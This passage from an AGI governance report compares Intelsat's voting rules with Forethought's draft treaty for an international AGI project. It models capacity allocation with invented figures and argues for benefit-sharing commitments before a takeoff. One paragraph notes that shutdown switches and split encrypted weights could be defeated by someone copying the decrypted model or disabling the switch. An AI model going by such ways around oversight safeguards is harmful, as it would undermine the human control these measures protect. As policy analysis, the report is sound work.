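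Voting power in Intelsat, the international satellite network, was based on use of the system, so the United States started with 60.1 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, which meant that some European members had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe couldn't block those decisions forever. The network covered every continent by 1969.

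Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that follow the rules would share 10 per cent, and other states and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies would hire out their skills to the project, and members would agree not to train the largest models outside the project without its approval.

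Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States has alone. Decisions on when to deploy a model or publish its weights would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The second condition matters more than it seems. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, so if companies bought all of the 23 per cent and the remaining shares made up the whole vote, the United States would have

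52 / 77 ≈ 68%

and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself. It would still need five other founders.

Members of the project would receive profits, influence and the right to buy frontier chips. Non-members would get a small share of the profits if they did not attack anyone or train very large models without permission. They could also cheaply buy restricted access to the models the project chose to make available, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

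Half of the 10 per cent would go to countries in equal parts and half by population. If 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified, one with 50 million people would get

5% / 190 + 5% × 50 / 8,000 ≈ 0.058%

of the profits. On an invented profit of $1 trillion, that is about $580 million, or less than $12 for each inhabitant. For such a country, the right to buy use of the model could matter more than the dividend.

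The United States might take over the project once it worked, so the draft puts half of the computing power in other founding countries and gives the leaders of every founding country a switch to shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the cooperation of two thirds of the founders.

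These measures are stronger than a written promise, but a model has to be decrypted to run, and someone who controlled the building might copy it then or disable the switch. The 2025 paper left open whether anybody could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. Forethought says its later proposal is almost certainly wrong in some details, and it only tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives. Like a single national project, a single international one would concentrate power and might be slow.

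Intelsat shows that a dominant country sometimes shares a technology it could have built alone. The United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed them to accept ground stations. It depends more on allies for AGI than it did for satellites, because it needs their chips and researchers. But AGI would also have far greater military value, which gives the United States more reason to keep control.

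### Who should get limited capacity first

Even with a promise of wide access, someone has to decide whom to serve first when capacity runs out. Doctors have long faced this problem with organs and vaccines. In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (*The Lancet*, 2009), Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel compared rules that treat people equally, favour the worst off, produce the greatest total benefit, or promote or reward usefulness to others. They concluded that no single principle is enough and a fair system has to combine several.

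They did not write about AI. The application below is this report's own, and all its numbers are invented. A public body has 100 units of a new model's capacity for one week, and four applicants want a total of 220. The body measures benefit in healthy years of life gained or their equivalent.

| Applicant | Units wanted | Benefit per unit | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 40 | 10 | Some patients will die within weeks without better treatment |
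| Cyber-defence agency | 20 | 8 | Protects systems that all the others depend on |
| Paying firms | 60 | 12 | Their products bring small gains to millions of people |
| The public | 100 | 3 | Every resident, including many who can't pay |

Each principle puts a different applicant first:

| Principle | Order | Units given | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of residents | Public, with no separate claim for organisations | Public 100 | 300 |
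| Priority to the worst off | Hospitals, public, agency, firms | Hospitals 40, public 60 | 580 |
| Greatest total benefit | Firms, hospitals, agency, public | Firms 60, hospitals 40 | 1,120 |
| Usefulness to others | Agency, hospitals, firms, public | Agency 20, hospitals 40, firms 40 | 1,040 |

What each applicant gets under equal treatment depends on whom the body treats as equals. If it treated the four applicants, rather than the residents, as equals, the agency would get its 20 units and the other three about 27 each. Project Glasswing's defenders-first access resembles the last row because it favours organisations whose work protects many others.

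Selling to the highest bidder would also favour the firms here, because they can pay more. If each unit they received brought a benefit of 5 instead of 12, they would rank behind the hospitals and the agency under the total-benefit rule, but they would still come first in an auction as long as they could outbid the others.

A mixed rule could give the hospitals 40 units and the agency, the firms and the public 20 each. Total benefit would be 860, 260 below the maximum. That loss seems reasonable for protecting shared systems and leaving nobody out, but people who care mainly about total benefit could fairly disagree.

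A takeoff would add the developer's own researchers as a fifth applicant. They could argue that a unit spent on the next model brings a benefit of 20 because that model will help everybody. They would then go first under the total-benefit rule, and they could make the same claim again the following week. Fixed minimum amounts for the other applicants would prevent them from being put off indefinitely, even if the researchers' estimate was honest.

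### Why several authors want commitments before a takeoff

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best time to agree on sharing is before anyone knows who will get superintelligence first. They imagine the United States and China each promising that, if it is first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of having everything.

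This follows if each additional part of the future is worth less than the one before. As an illustration, let the value of a share *s* be √*s*, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as everything. The guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. A country that gives itself a chance *p* of winning everything, and otherwise expects nothing, prefers the guaranteed share when

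*s* > *p*²

If the leading country thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, it will find any share above 25 per cent attractive. At 80 per cent, it will want more than 64 per cent. An equal split appeals to it only while it puts its chances below about 71 per cent. Once it is sure of winning, it has no selfish reason to give anything away.

The argument is weaker for countries that mainly want to be stronger than their rivals. Bostrom notes that many people and states have such preferences, which no amount of wealth can satisfy if a rival has as much. Fear of losing could still lead these countries to an agreement, but they would be harder to satisfy.

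Weaker parties also lose bargaining power if they wait to negotiate access. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a point in an intelligence explosion after which the first project to build AGI determines what happens. That project might give power back to others, for instance by publishing the weights, but only if it chose to. Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for a company that breaks its promises, but that threat stops working once AI can do their research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers.

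Treaties also take time. Intelsat's founders reached their first agreement two years after the American law that started the process, which was quick because there were few of them and they postponed the difficult questions. The United States got favourable terms at first in return for a promise to renegotiate. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent.

Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies risked little by waiting. A takeoff might widen the leader's advantage, which would give it less reason to accept new terms. Forethought's draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI for a final agreement, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. If progress were ten times as fast as in 2024, those five years would bring 50 years of progress at the 2024 pace. The founders would therefore need their switches and their parts of the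 weights from the first day, because they might have nothing left to bargain with when the final talks began.
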